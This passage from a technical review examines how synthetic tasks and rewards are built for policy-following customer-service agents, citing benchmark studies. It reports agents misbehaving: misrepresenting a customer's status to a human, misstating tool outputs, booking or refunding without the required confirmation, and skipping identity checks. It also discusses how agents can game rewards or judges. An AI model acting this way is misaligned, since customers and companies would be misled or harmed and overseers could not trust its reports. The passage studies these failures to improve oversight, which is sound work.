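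A gate also covers only part of a policy. The compiler found rules in 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy, and the gate doesn't control what the agent tells the customer. For a company, a gate makes sense as a safeguard around a trained agent. In the banking task with the lost wallet, a gate could stop the agent from freezing the card, but the agent would still have to work out that the rules require cancelling it and find the tool to do so.

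## Creating tasks and example trajectories

An agent learns little from an environment that rejects forbidden changes if no customer ever asks for one. In LOGIGEN's travel portal, for example, a trip can have at most three flights. If every trip starts empty and most customers want a single flight, an agent can ignore the limit and still reach the correct final state. A developer therefore needs tasks in which the final state depends on whether the agent follows the business policy.

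### Starting one step from a limit

LOGIGEN uses a language-model agent called the Set Designer to fill the database before any task exists. If a rule allows at most N of something, the Set Designer starts the count at N − 1. For example, if a trip can have at most three flights, the Set Designer creates a trip with two, so the agent can practise booking a third when the customer asks and refusing a fourth. If the trip already had three, the agent could only practise refusing. If a rule has no number, the Set Designer looks for a state in which the agent can take one more permitted action before the next would break the rule.

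The Set Designer also adds records and customers that make the right choice harder to find. Zeng and colleagues list four kinds of each. The examples here are invented and based on the airline customer who wants to fly on Sunday instead of Friday.

| What the Set Designer adds | Example |
|---|---|
| Trade-offs | A cheap Sunday flight with a long stopover and an expensive nonstop one |
| Distractors | A cheap flight that leaves just after midnight on Monday |
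| Substitutes | Two nearly identical Sunday flights |
| Noise | Hundreds of flights on other routes |
| Mismatched users | A customer whose fare does not allow the change |
| Entangled users | A customer whose later bookings depend on this flight |
| Rookies | A customer who doesn't know the booking number or the fare rules |
| Edge users | A customer who booked 23 hours ago, when free cancellation ends after 24 |

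This works only if the policy has limits that a short conversation can reach, such as three flights per trip, and if the triggers work. The published travel portal doesn't update its flight count when the agent adds a booking, so if a trip started with two flights, the portal would accept a third and then a fourth. The agent would then learn the wrong response even though the Set Designer had created the right situation.

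Starting near a limit plausibly helps, but the benefit is unmeasured because the published experiments compare training methods rather than starting states. Training mostly on difficult cases may also make models worse at simple ones. *Trajectory2Gym*, which concentrates on complex interactions, improved its models on most tests, but their scores on one set of simple function calls fell by 6 to 13 points at four of five model sizes. The paper's hypothesis is that the models had learned to gather information even when the request called for one immediate action. A developer can reduce this risk by mixing in ordinary requests.

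### Exploring first and writing the request afterwards

LOGIGEN creates the task from a starting state by forward synthesis. Two language models, together called the Explorer, look for a path that the rules allow. One plays a client with a goal, and the other plays a consultant who knows the policy and can read and change the database.

The published travel task involves a director who wants backup arrangements for a board meeting. The following steps are a reconstruction from the general procedure and assume that the trip already has two flights:

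1. The consultant reads the trip's records and the policy, then lists what is possible, such as adding a third flight, adding a hotel or cancelling a pending flight.
2. The client picks a goal from the list, in this case a backup flight and hotel.
3. The client asks for business class at under $500 and chooses an option by describing it. The consultant works out which identifiers the database needs.
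4. The consultant inserts the booking. If it marks the manager's approval as pending, a trigger rejects the booking because this flight doesn't need approval. The consultant corrects the entry and tries again.
5. The client asks for a hotel from a preferred vendor for around $250. The consultant books it, and the database marks it as reimbursable.
6. The program saves the final database as the target state.

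The client can be vague, change its mind or add demands. If a rule blocks a request, the consultant explains the problem and suggests alternatives. The pipeline abandons an exploration that has irreversibly moved away from the goal, for example after repeated violations that reveal nothing new.

The pipeline removes the consultant's tool calls and reasoning because they would reveal the solution. It keeps only what the client said or could see and turns this into instructions for the user simulator. The director's instructions cover what the director wants and why, but contain no tool names or table layouts. The simulated director must ask for the flight first, not mention the hotel until the flight is booked, and finally request a check that everything complies with company policy. The agent in training receives the policy, the tools and the starting database, but not the target state, which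 only the scoring program has.

Unlike in reverse synthesis, the number of flights on the trip can change what the consultant does next. The target state comes from execution, so at least one sequence of calls leads to it. The target could still be wrong, because the consultant may have broken a rule that no trigger enforces.

Forward synthesis can also favour requests that succeed. The client picks its goal from a list of possible ones, so tasks that should end in a complete refusal are probably rare. Forbidden requests can still come up during the conversation, and Zeng and colleagues label 2,384 tasks as adversarial, including tasks where customers have false beliefs or make stubborn demands. But the director in the published example has no false beliefs and asks only for things the policy allows.

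The example is also a weak test of the approval rule. Its instructions mention the waiver for directors' flights under $500, which makes no difference at the original $1,000 limit, and the database sets the approval status to "not required" by default. An agent that never read the rule could therefore get this part right.

### Requests with one correct result

The travel task has a more serious problem. The director asks the agent for flight options, but the database has no table of available flights, and its list of hotel vendors has no prices. The instructions don't specify which flight code and prices should appear in the target state either. The state check compares every value except automatic row numbers and timestamps, so an agent could follow every rule and still fail because it entered a $450 flight where the target has a $480 one. Older bookings in the starting database might supply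 the missing values, but the instructions don't refer the agent to them.

This fault cannot affect most of the dataset. To make example trajectories, Zeng and colleagues had a separate teacher model attempt the tasks in the role of the agent being trained, with a simulated customer. The teacher reached the target state in 74.2% of attempts. If it attempted every task equally often, at most about a quarter of the tasks can be impossible. Developers can find such tasks by running several attempts at each task and comparing the final states of the attempts that followed the rules.

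*CoVe* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) prevents the problem by setting the correct result first. Its program draws goals from the database, such as cancelling one order and returning an item from another. It then replaces the exact identifiers with descriptions a customer might give. An order number becomes a few of the items in the order, a user ID becomes an email address or a name and postcode, and a payment method becomes a credit card ending in certain digits. The program checks that each description fits only one record. A customer can then ask about "the order with the blue shirt and the leather shoes", and the agent has to find it.

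The simulated customer reveals these goals gradually. Afterwards, the program uses the original goals as a checklist. The agent may reach each goal by any valid route but must not make unnecessary changes. For supervised fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues keep only trajectories with a perfect score.

Training on 12,000 of these trajectories raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score on τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks from 32.6% to 51.2%. When Chen and colleagues trained the same model on 5,000 trajectories from each of three sources, it scored 44.7% with CoVe's data, 41.7% with APIGen-MT's and 39.7% with Simia's. The 3-point lead over APIGen-MT could be due to chance. The 6.5-point gain from increasing CoVe's data from 5,000 to 12,000 trajectories is more convincing.

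The new database generated for this work has different contents from the benchmark's but the same style. The agent still trained for the same two kinds of business that the benchmark covers.

Chen and colleagues consider every task solvable because its goals come from existing records. But the policy may forbid a customer from cancelling an order that is in the records. If the checklist included that cancellation, an agent that correctly refused would miss a goal and the filter would discard its trajectory, while an agent that broke the rule would pass if the tool allowed the cancellation. To use this method for refusals, a developer would first have to check each goal against the policy, then count a forbidden goal as satisfied only if the record stays unchanged.

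Trajectory2Task, another pipeline, targets this gap with requests that are ambiguous, change partway through or cannot be fulfilled.

### Harder versions of the same task

Another way to get difficult tasks is to start with easy ones whose answers are known. COVERT, the method Xu and colleagues developed for single-call tasks, first builds a collection of simple examples by having a language model write new ones from existing ones. Programs check the format and the tool's requirements, and a judge model checks that the call makes sense. Examples that pass can then be used to write more.

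The pipeline then makes the examples harder in six ways. For a question about Tesla's share price, it can add similar-looking tools, refer to the company indirectly, return the price in another format or put it in a long log. These four changes don't affect the correct call or the final answer, so a program can score the attempt. The pipeline can also return an error or a wrong result, or make the request incomplete or impossible with the available tools. The agent should then report the problem, answer without a tool or ask for clarification, and a judge model scores the response.

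Reinforcement learning on these variants raised a 14-billion-parameter model's overall ACEBench score from 53.0% to 59.3%. On tasks with missing or faulty details, where training on TOUCAN had caused a collapse, the score rose slightly, from 68.6% to 70.4%. On longer agent tasks, it fell from 14.0% to 13.0%, similar to the small drop on BFCL's multi-turn cases.

Applying it to tasks with a business policy takes more care, because a small addition to the database can change the correct answer. If a customer wants the cheapest Sunday flight, adding a cheaper Sunday flight as a distractor makes the old target state wrong. A developer would have to solve each new version again in the environment, or limit the changes to ones that cannot affect the answer, such as adding flights on other routes.

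It may be just as useful to vary a task so that the correct answer changes. A developer could give the same request to two customers, one with two flights on the trip and one with three, or one with a standard fare and one with the cheapest. An agent that always makes the change, or always refuses it, would fail one of the two versions. Because only one relevant fact differs, the agent couldn't infer the answer from the customer's wording or the type of task.

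### Deciding which tasks to make next

A pipeline can produce thousands of correct tasks that exercise the same few skills. *Trajectory2Gym* found that, of 34,772 trajectories that had passed its checks, 40.9% offered at most two decisions to learn from, and only 10.0% contained a usable decision after a real error.

Its remedy is to describe each trajectory as a path through a small set of general steps. Suppose a customer wants to cancel two orders and update a third. The agent looks up an email address and gets an error, asks for a name and postcode, tries again, reads the orders, gets confirmation, cancels two and updates the third. The program counts how many trajectories follow each path. If n(p) is the number that follow path p and d is the desired number, the shortage is

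max(0, d − n(p))

When a path has too few trajectories, a language model writes a request and a suitable starting state, and a teacher model carries out the task. The new trajectory counts towards the path only if the path appears in the log. Random selection would often miss rare paths. If a path occurs in only one of 35,000 trajectories and a developer picks 15,000 at random, the chance of missing it is 1 − 15,000/35,000, or 57%.

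*Trajectory2Gym* also selects which steps in a successful trajectory the model should imitate. A teacher may know an account number that the agent has not yet seen, and a model that imitates its call would learn to guess. The pipeline therefore marks step t for imitation only if

mₜ = R · q · eₜ · vₜ = 1

Each factor is 0 or 1. R is 1 if the whole attempt succeeded, q if the required actions happened in the right order, eₜ if the call ran without error, and vₜ if the tool and identifiers it used were already visible to the agent. Failed calls stay in the transcript to show why the agent changed course, but the model is not trained to repeat them.

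In one retail task, the customer wants to change both the delivery address and the items. If the agent changes the items first, the order's status changes and the address can no longer be updated, even though every call up to that point looks fine individually. However, none of the four factors is a complete policy check. A call can use visible identifiers, run without error and belong to a successful attempt, yet break a rule that neither the tool nor the final check covers.

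Supervised fine-tuning on this data raised an 8-billion-parameter model's τ²-bench score from 25.0% to 74.2%, without reinforcement learning. Smaller experiments on the same model measured the effects of separate parts of the method as changes in the average score across the original τ-bench, τ²-bench and BFCL.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Add tasks for rare paths | 3.6 |
| Imitate only steps that the agent could justify | 2.8 |
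| Select trajectories by path instead of at random | 2.3 |
| Give every trajectory equal weight in training | 8.0 |

Each result comes from a single run, and one airline task can move the average by 0.56 points, so the first three gains are uncertain. Adding tasks also increased the amount of data. The largest gain came from weighting conversations equally in training, not from how the tasks were made. A long conversation can become several training examples, and ordinary averaging gives it more weight. If one conversation becomes three examples and another becomes one, their weights are 3/4 and 1/4. Equal weighting, which would give each 1/2, raised the τ²-bench score from 52.5% to 74.2% with the same trajectories and the same imitated steps. A developer who compares two datasets without controlling for this could easily mistake a weighting effect for a difference in data quality.

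Raising the target above two trajectories per path did not help. The three-benchmark average was 72.3% with a target of two, 70.6% with three and 69.4% with four, even though the larger targets produced more training data. These were also single runs, but they give no reason to add more variations on paths the data already covers.

SENTINEL aims new tasks at the model's current failures instead of at gaps in the dataset.

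### A pipeline that revises its own instructions

AReaL-SEA, Gao and colleagues' data system, responds to failures in its own data production. It begins by writing many pairs of plans. One plan in each pair describes the tasks to create, including their difficulty, the tools they should require and the customer's style. The other describes how to judge those tasks. The model writing the plans receives the earlier ones to help it avoid repeating them.

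Each pair then runs separately. One agent writes tasks and another checks them. Two models act out the conversation for each accepted task, and another agent judges the trajectory. If the trajectory fails, this agent decides whether the task or the assistant caused the failure. A further agent looks for patterns in the failures and revises both plans before the next round. For example, if many customers lack a detail they need, the revised plan can require that detail in their instructions.

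To test the parts of this system, Gao and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on different versions of the data, using only supervised fine-tuning, and measured its success on τ²-bench's airline tasks. For comparison, human experts designed a pipeline and refined its prompts by hand.

| Training data | pass^1 | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 18.0% | 56.0% |
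| Expert-designed pipeline | 52.0% | 30.0% | 72.0% |
| Full AReaL-SEA, 64 prompt sets | 56.0% | 38.0% | 66.0% |
| Without validation | 50.0% | 28.0% | 58.0% |
| Without revision | 44.0% | 28.0% | 58.0% |
| 4 prompt sets instead of 64 | 42.5% | 28.0% | 60.0% |

The full system did about as well as the experts. Its four-point lead on pass^1 could be due to chance, since there were only 50 tasks. The model trained on the experts' data solved more tasks at least once in four attempts (36, compared with 33 for the full system's model), but the full system's model solved more tasks all four times (19, compared with 15).

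The losses from removing revision or variety are larger and more convincing. With only four prompt sets, training improved the model by 4.5 points instead of 18. This suggests that many similar examples help much less than varied ones, as *Trajectory2Gym* also found. If the reduced versions also produced fewer trajectories, that would explain part of the loss.

Revising both plans is risky because the pipeline can lower its failure rate either by writing better tasks or by judging them less strictly, and a developer can't tell which happened from the failure rate alone. The airline results suggest that revision did improve the data. A developer who copies the method should still keep a fixed set of tasks with known faults and check after each round that the judge still rejects them.

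### What a verified trajectory costs

LOGIGEN's published costs let us estimate the price of this kind of data. Zeng and colleagues report more than 20,000 tasks in over 2,000 environments, or about ten per environment, across eight fields including travel, retail, healthcare and finance. But their counts by difficulty (51 simple tasks, 6,161 intermediate and 3,788 advanced) add up to 10,000. They may have graded only about half of the tasks, or the larger figure may count something else, such as the 20,000 verified trajectories used for training.

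The estimate below divides the cost of each stage by its success rate. It assumes that the published costs are for one attempt, that failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, and that the pipeline retries until it succeeds. It splits the cost of building an environment across ten tasks. It isn't clear whether the Set Designer makes one starting state per environment or one per task, so the last two columns cover both cases.

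| Stage | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success | Per trajectory, one starting state per environment | Per trajectory, one starting state per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architect | ¥1.22 | 68.5% | ¥1.78 | ¥0.18 | ¥0.18 |
| Set Designer | ¥1.61 | 72.8% | ¥2.21 | ¥0.22 | ¥2.21 |
| Explorer | ¥1.24 | 99.3% | ¥1.25 | ¥1.25 | ¥1.25 |
| Teacher and simulated customer | ¥1.43 | 74.2% | ¥1.93 | ¥1.93 | ¥1.93 |
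| Total | | | | ¥3.58 | ¥5.57 |

A verified trajectory therefore costs roughly 3.6 to 5.6 yuan, or less than a dollar. If the pipeline discards a task when the teacher fails instead of retrying, the cost is 4.2 to 6.8 yuan. If there are only 10,000 tasks (five per environment), it is 4.0 to 5.7 yuan.

These figures are probably somewhat high for the models used. Zeng and colleagues assume that the provider charges full price each time a model rereads the conversation, but many providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed. The price of reading matters because the Set Designer, for instance, reads about 795,000 tokens per attempt and writes fewer than 6,000.

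The Explorer's success rate of 99.3% is weak evidence of quality, because any valid state it reaches becomes the target, which leaves it few ways to fail. The teacher has to reach a fixed target from the customer's account, and it fails about a quarter of the time.

At these prices, 20,000 verified trajectories cost about 72,000 to 111,000 yuan, or roughly $10,000 to $16,000. Simulating customers during reinforcement learning could cost more. LOGIGEN's run of 1,000 steps, with 64 tasks per step and eight rollouts per task, involves 512,000 conversations. If the simulated customer costs 0.24 yuan per conversation, as it does in the teacher's conversations, simulating customers for the whole run would cost about 123,000 yuan, not counting the processors that train the model.

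Token cost is therefore not the main constraint for a company or a funded research group. The estimate leaves out the work of designing the pipeline and, above all, finding faults, such as a flight limit that never takes effect or a target state that the customer's request doesn't determine. Checking 20,000 tasks at ten minutes each would take a person more than 3,300 hours.

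## Checking trajectories and setting the reward

Once a task has a target state, a program has to score each attempt. The score determines which examples are kept for supervised fine-tuning and serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. Training does little to teach the model to follow a rule that doesn't affect the score.

### Counting the rows that differ

LOGIGEN measures the distance between two database states a and b by counting rows:

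D(a, b) = Σ |rows(T, a) △ rows(T, b)|

The sum runs over the tables T, and △ selects the rows that appear in only one of the two states. The program ignores automatic row numbers and timestamps. An attempt succeeds only if the distance between its final state and the target is 0.

For reinforcement learning, Zeng and colleagues also score progress after each turn. If D₀ is the distance from the starting state to the target and Dₜ is the distance after turn t, the progress score is

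Pₜ = 1 − min(Dₜ, D₀) / (D₀ + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The reward for a turn is

rₜ = Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁ if the call goes through
rₜ = −λ if a trigger rejects it

where λ is a fixed penalty.

Suppose the target adds one flight and one hotel to a business trip and changes nothing else. The starting distance is 2.

| Calls so far | Rows that differ from the target | Progress | Reward for the last call |
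|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | – |
| Right flight | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Right flight, right hotel | 0 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Wrong flight | 3, capped at 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong flight, right flight | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Right flight, wrong flight | 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Any of these, then a rejected call | unchanged | unchanged | −λ |

A wrong flight carries no penalty as the first booking but a penalty of 0.5 after a correct one, because the formula caps the distance at its starting value. The cap also means that a correct flight booked after the wrong one earns no reward. The rewards for accepted calls still add up to the final progress score, so the cap mainly changes which call is penalized. LOGIGEN's training uses only the negative step rewards, so an early wrong booking does not receive the extra penalty that a later one does.

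The cap has a larger effect on requests the agent should refuse. If the target is the same as the starting state, D₀ is 0 and the progress score is 1 whatever the agent changes. A forbidden change that no trigger rejects therefore gets a step reward of 0, and only the final success test can catch it.

Changing a row also counts as two differences. If the agent has to move a Friday flight to Sunday, the starting distance is 2 because the old row and the new row both count. If the agent gets the date right but the price wrong, the distance stays at 2 and the agent earns no reward.

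### Booking without asking

The travel policy requires the agent to summarize each change and get a "yes" before making it. Suppose one agent does this for the flight and the hotel, while another books them without asking. Both agents add the same two rows, earn 0.5 for each row, and pass the final test.

Zeng and colleagues describe their evaluation as "path-independent" and present this as an advantage. It is an advantage when the agent can look things up in any order. But a path-independent evaluation doesn't check whether the agent obtained a required confirmation, because the confirmation is part of the path.

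GRPO does not correct this. If eight rollouts all reach the target but four skip the confirmation, all eight get the same reward and an advantage of zero. Training could even discourage asking for confirmation, since every extra exchange is another chance for the conversation to go wrong before the agent reaches the target.

The same problem affects supervised fine-tuning. Zeng and colleagues write that keeping only successful trajectories guarantees that the examples satisfy the compiled policy. At best, the filter guarantees this for the rules in the triggers. If a teacher booked without asking, its trajectory would pass the filter, and the model would learn to do the same.

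An attempt that reaches the correct final state while breaking the business policy on the way is called a corrupt success.

### How common corrupt successes are

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for corrupt successes on τ-bench. They used the three models from Cao's policy audit (GPT-5, Kimi and Mistral), again with four attempts at each task. GPT-5 then judged the trajectories, using the policy, the task's reference information and the full transcript. For each failure, it had to identify the turn responsible. Six of its questions decided whether a success was clean:

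- Did the agent's actions follow the policy?
- Did the agent describe the policy correctly?
- Did its claims about what it had done match its tool calls?
- Did it report prices, times and other data as the tools had returned them?
- Did it respect the customer's stated wishes?
- Did it answer the customer's direct questions or explain why it couldn't?

An attempt kept its success only if the answer to all six was yes. This gate removed between 27% and 78% of the successes.

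| Model and domain | Success | Success with no violation | Corrupt share of successes | pass^4 | pass^4 with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Kimi, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| Mistral, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

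In retail, Mistral scores higher than Kimi on ordinary success but lower once violations count. A developer who chose a teacher by ordinary success would therefore choose the model that breaks more rules.

Some of the violations are serious. In one GPT-5 attempt, a customer with a delayed flight claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, but transferred her to a human employee with a note calling her a Gold member. The employee might have given her compensation she wasn't entitled to. The attempt passed because the database was supposed to stay unchanged, and it did.

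In another case, Kimi told a customer that a flight left at 5 p.m. when the tool had returned 11 p.m. The customer wanted the refund on a certificate, but the tool rejected this, so Kimi put the money on a gift card without asking. The target state also used the gift card, so the final database matched it exactly.

Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged. They upheld 30 of 32 flags for GPT-5, 34 of 36 for Kimi and 60 of 63 for Mistral. Without the two mistaken flags for GPT-5, the corrupt share of its airline successes would drop only from about 27% to 25%. They also checked a separate random sample of 150 judgements, most of them about what agents said, and upheld 134.

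These checks show that the flags are mostly right, but they don't show how many violations the judge missed, because the full review covered only flagged cases. GPT-5 also judged its own trajectories and might have been lenient with them.

Some flags depend on the unclear clauses discussed earlier. The judge flagged Kimi for not mentioning the cabin upgrade when it said that basic economy bookings cannot be modified, and flagged Mistral for offering to modify such a booking. Other flags arose because the simulated customer sometimes agreed to an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent could not act.

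The gate also treats every violation alike, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. Misstating a baggage allowance disqualifies an attempt just as making an unauthorized payment does. The figures therefore measure how many successes had at least one violation, and the share that would have harmed a customer or the company must be smaller.

### When most violations are a matter of format

In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) report an even higher rate. Their tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract rules from the agent's instructions, then uses judges to check each trajectory against them. Of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet trajectories with a perfect τ²-bench score, 48 (83%) contained at least one procedural violation.

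Most of the violations they counted broke a formatting rule that forbids the agent from writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. This rule accounted for 449 of the 723 violations across all 140 Claude trajectories, including failed ones. Sharma and colleagues appear to say that 128 of the 140 trajectories broke it. If so, at most 12 followed it, so at least 46 of the 58 perfect trajectories must have broken it. Violations of this one rule would then account for almost all of the 83%.

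The habit breaks the written policy, and it could matter if the message announces a result before the tool has returned one. But it rarely affects the customer, and it is easy to fix because the program that runs the tools can reject such messages. GPT-4.1 did it only 29 times, and o4-mini never did.

The more important findings are that o4-mini seven times changed an account without the required identity check, and that Claude did arithmetic 11 times without calling the required calculator. Claude also skipped 30 verifications, but some of these skips may not violate the policy. In the published example, the requirement to look up a booking again after cancelling it comes from a plan that AgentPex generated, not from the airline's rules.

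Human annotators reviewed only 15 of AgentPex's judgements, from the telecom domain, and upheld all 13 violations among them. AgentPex can count one mistake under two headings, which inflates the number of violations but not the number of trajectories with at least one violation.

Pressure from customers may make the problem worse. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) presents a benchmark that puts agents under simulated pressure, such as urgency or appeals to authority, and checks their whole trajectories against rules taken from regulations. Agents that still succeeded under pressure often followed the rules much less closely.

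### Correct work marked wrong

A state check can also fail an agent that did everything right. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 496 attempts from four tool-use benchmarks. The experts disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts (18.5%). On τ²-bench's retail set, they disagreed with 11 of 112 verdicts. The benchmark had failed eight correct attempts and passed three bad ones.

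In one example from Vaghasiya and colleagues (listed under retail, although it concerns flights), a customer cancels two bookings and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent adds $402 and $306 correctly and answers $708. Its tool calls and final database are also correct, but the attempt fails because the answer doesn't contain "1628", a total that includes the cancelled flights. In training, this task would reward an agent for giving the customer the wrong total.

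One of the three bad passes is less clearly bad. The customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without returning anything. The experts called this a failure because they judged whether the customer's goal had been achieved. But the task's target was an unchanged database, so the policy may have forbidden the return. For business policies, experts need to judge whether the agent did what the rules allow, not whether the customer got what they wanted.

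Exact comparison causes many of the errors. On BFCL, where the experts disagreed with 40 of 200 verdicts, some attempts failed over punctuation or fields unrelated to the request. LOGIGEN's strict comparison runs the same risk. For example, every trip in its travel portal needs a stated purpose, and two agents could word the same purpose differently.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's ThinkingBox, which instead uses separate checks for each task. The checks require the right changes and reject extra ones, but accept any valid path. The reward is the product of the checks, so a single failure makes it 0. Training on this reward raised a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the ThinkingBox benchmark from 51.7% to 60.8%.

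This makes the state check more accurate, but the check still doesn't cover the conversation. The ThinkingBox paper describes updating a record before getting a required confirmation as a typical failure. Yet the paper excludes tasks whose checks depended on the sequence of tool calls, and only 30 of the 507 remaining tasks check the agent's final message. An agent that changes the right record without asking for confirmation would pass most of these tasks.

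### Rule checks as part of the reward

Several studies from 2026 put procedural checks directly into the training reward. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes this in the most detail. A program checks each action against the situation just before it. If the action breaks a rule, the part of the output that made the call receives a penalty. If the action fulfils a duty, such as a required check, that part receives a credit. The reward for completing the task remains, but the program normalizes it separately from the penalties and credits so that neither dominates the other.

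In the earlier case, where all eight rollouts reached the target and four skipped the confirmation, the outcome gave no signal. Suppose, as a simplification, that each rollout also gets a path score of −1 if it skipped the confirmation and 0 if it asked. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the rollouts that asked have an advantage of +1 and those that skipped have −1. The model can then learn from the penalty even though every rollout reached the target.

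Li and Shi tested this on small customer-service and system-administration tasks with rules such as "read before you change" and "do not repeat a request that was just refused". Models trained only on the outcome solved the tasks but broke rules in nearly every attempt. The full method cut violations almost to zero while success stayed high in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt with the penalty. However, the model solved only about 10% of the tasks with the penalty and 12% without it, so this test can't show whether a capable agent would keep its success rate.

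The penalty doesn't work without a reward for completing the task. When Li and Shi removed that reward, success fell to zero in every run, because an agent can avoid the penalty by doing nothing. They also found training unreliable without the credits and a few example trajectories that followed the rules, because training can't reinforce a behavior, such as asking for confirmation, that never appears in a rollout.

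Other studies use similar checks:

- *AgentLTL* (2026) gives weights to rules about which tools the agent must call, in what order and how often, and adds the result to a GRPO reward. Compliance and correct answers both improved during training.
- *StateAlign* (2026) trains on short interactions. If the agent tries the main action before getting the information it needs from the user or a tool, the attempt ends with a reward of zero.
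- *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) scores tool calls for office software by their order and argument values, in under a second and without calling the real service.

The main obstacle is writing the rules. Li and Shi wrote theirs by hand and tested only a few simple ones, so their results don't show that the method works for a policy as long as τ²-bench's. *MANTRA* (2026) automates part of this work by turning procedure manuals into checks on the whole trajectory and validating them with a logic solver. It builds these checks for testing, but a developer could also use them as training rewards. The confirmation gate built from τ²-bench's policies could be used the same way if it recorded violations instead of blocking them.

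A program can easily tell whether the customer replied between the agent's summary and the booking, but it can't reliably tell whether the reply meant "yes". In training, the developer controls the simulated customer. The developer could have it attach a hidden label to each message, stating which change the customer agrees to. The program could then compare the label with the booking that followed. None of these studies describes such a label.

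### Rewards with several parts

Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, present PROVE, an IBM method that scores tool calls against a reference sequence without using a judge model. Its reward is a weighted sum:

R = 0.5 × validity + 0.5 × coverage + 0.15 × efficiency + 0.2 × names + 0.1 × values

- Validity is the average score of the agent's calls. Each call earns a third for naming an existing tool, a third for supplying the required arguments in the right format and a third for running without an error.
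- Coverage is the share of reference calls that the agent made after the calls they depend on. A call counts if it has the right tool and argument names, even if the values are wrong.
- Efficiency is 0 or negative. With g reference calls, the agent may make B = g + ⌈g/2⌉ calls for free. If it makes n calls and n is larger than B, the score is −0.5 × (n − B) / B.
- Names is the share of the agent's calls that use a tool from the reference.
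- Values is the share of argument values that match the reference, among the calls that coverage has paired up.

This reward is more lenient than ASTRA's, which lowers the score for every call beyond the minimum. With four reference calls, the agent can make two more without a penalty, perhaps to check a fare or an identity.

Training with PROVE raised the τ²-bench scores of four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters by 3.5 to 6.8 points. Imitating the same data lowered the scores of three of them by 5 to 14 points. The gains therefore came more from the reward than from the examples, but they were modest, and the best model still succeeded only 31.3% of the time.

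PROVE is a poor substitute for a state check. Suppose the reference books a flight and a hotel with five arguments each, and the agent gets only the flight number wrong. If the server accepts the call, the agent scores 1.29 instead of the maximum 1.30. GRPO can magnify this gap if nothing else differs within the group, but a single failed call elsewhere would outweigh it.

The ordering test also has a narrow purpose. A language model decides which tools depend on each other, for example because one needs the other's output. The test would cover a rule that the agent must verify a customer's identity before discussing a booking only if that rule matched such a dependency. When Abdelaziz and colleagues removed the coverage part, the τ²-bench score rose from 28.6% to 29.0%. Removing the part that compares values lowered the score by 4.2 points.

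PROVE handles refusals crudely. In examples where the agent should not act, the agent earns a reward of 1 if it makes no tool calls and 0 otherwise. This rule suits requests that no tool can handle, but an airline agent usually has to look up the fare before it can refuse a change, and the rule would penalize that lookup.

*EnvFactory* combines a comparison of calls with a state check:

R = α × calls + (1 − α) × state − γ × length

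It combines them because neither is enough alone. Two correct attempts can make their lookups in a different order, and attempts that end in the same state can differ in how they got there. The combination still can't detect a missing confirmation, because the reference consists of tool calls and the confirmation is a message.

### Model judges and their noise

A language model can judge clauses that a program can't, such as whether the agent described the refund rules correctly. But its verdicts vary. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench, a benchmark that relies on a judge, 23 times with the same agent and settings. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Some of this variation came from the agent, which attempted the tasks afresh each time, and the rest came from the judge, which wrote new grading criteria for every run. A developer can remove the noise from changing criteria by fixing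 them in advance.

Judges can also be too strict. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) reports a test in which a second model approved or blocked each call according to a company's written procedure. The second model stopped 98% of the forbidden tasks, but the agent completed only 24% of the permitted ones. When the agent was instead given the procedure in its instructions, 94% of the forbidden tasks were stopped and 64% of the permitted ones were completed.

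Small error rates matter more in GRPO than in a benchmark. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 5% of clean trajectories and the agent has learned to succeed without violations. In a group of eight, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. A single false flag gives the wrongly flagged rollout an advantage of −2.65, whereas all eight advantages would be zero without the judge. As the agent improves, the judge's mistakes make up a larger share of its training signal.

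A learned judge's random mistakes partly cancel out over many tasks, but its systematic ones don't. If the judge rewards a certain phrase, the agent can learn to use the phrase instead of following the rule. For this reason, Li and Shi advise against using a learned judge to reward compliance.

The same judge does much less harm as a filter for supervised fine-tuning. If it wrongly flags a good trajectory, that trajectory is discarded, and replacing it costs less than a dollar. AgentPex's checks cost about $0.019 per trajectory, or around $380 for 20,000. Running them on all 512,000 conversations of a LOGIGEN-sized reinforcement-learning run would cost about $10,000, which is affordable, but the resulting reward would be noisy.

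If a developer does use a judge in the reward, the judge should run after the state check and be unable to overrule it. Tool-Veritas, the benchmark that Vaghasiya and colleagues built after their audit, works this way. Its verdicts matched the experts' in 401 of 420 cases, and in the other 19 it was stricter. That is higher than the 90% agreement on τ²-bench's retail set, but Tool-Veritas uses different tasks, which its own team designed.

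### Which check for which clause

The methods cover different parts of a policy.

| Clause | State check | Rule check on the trajectory | PROVE | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most three flights per trip | yes, if the target is right | yes | no | yes, with errors |
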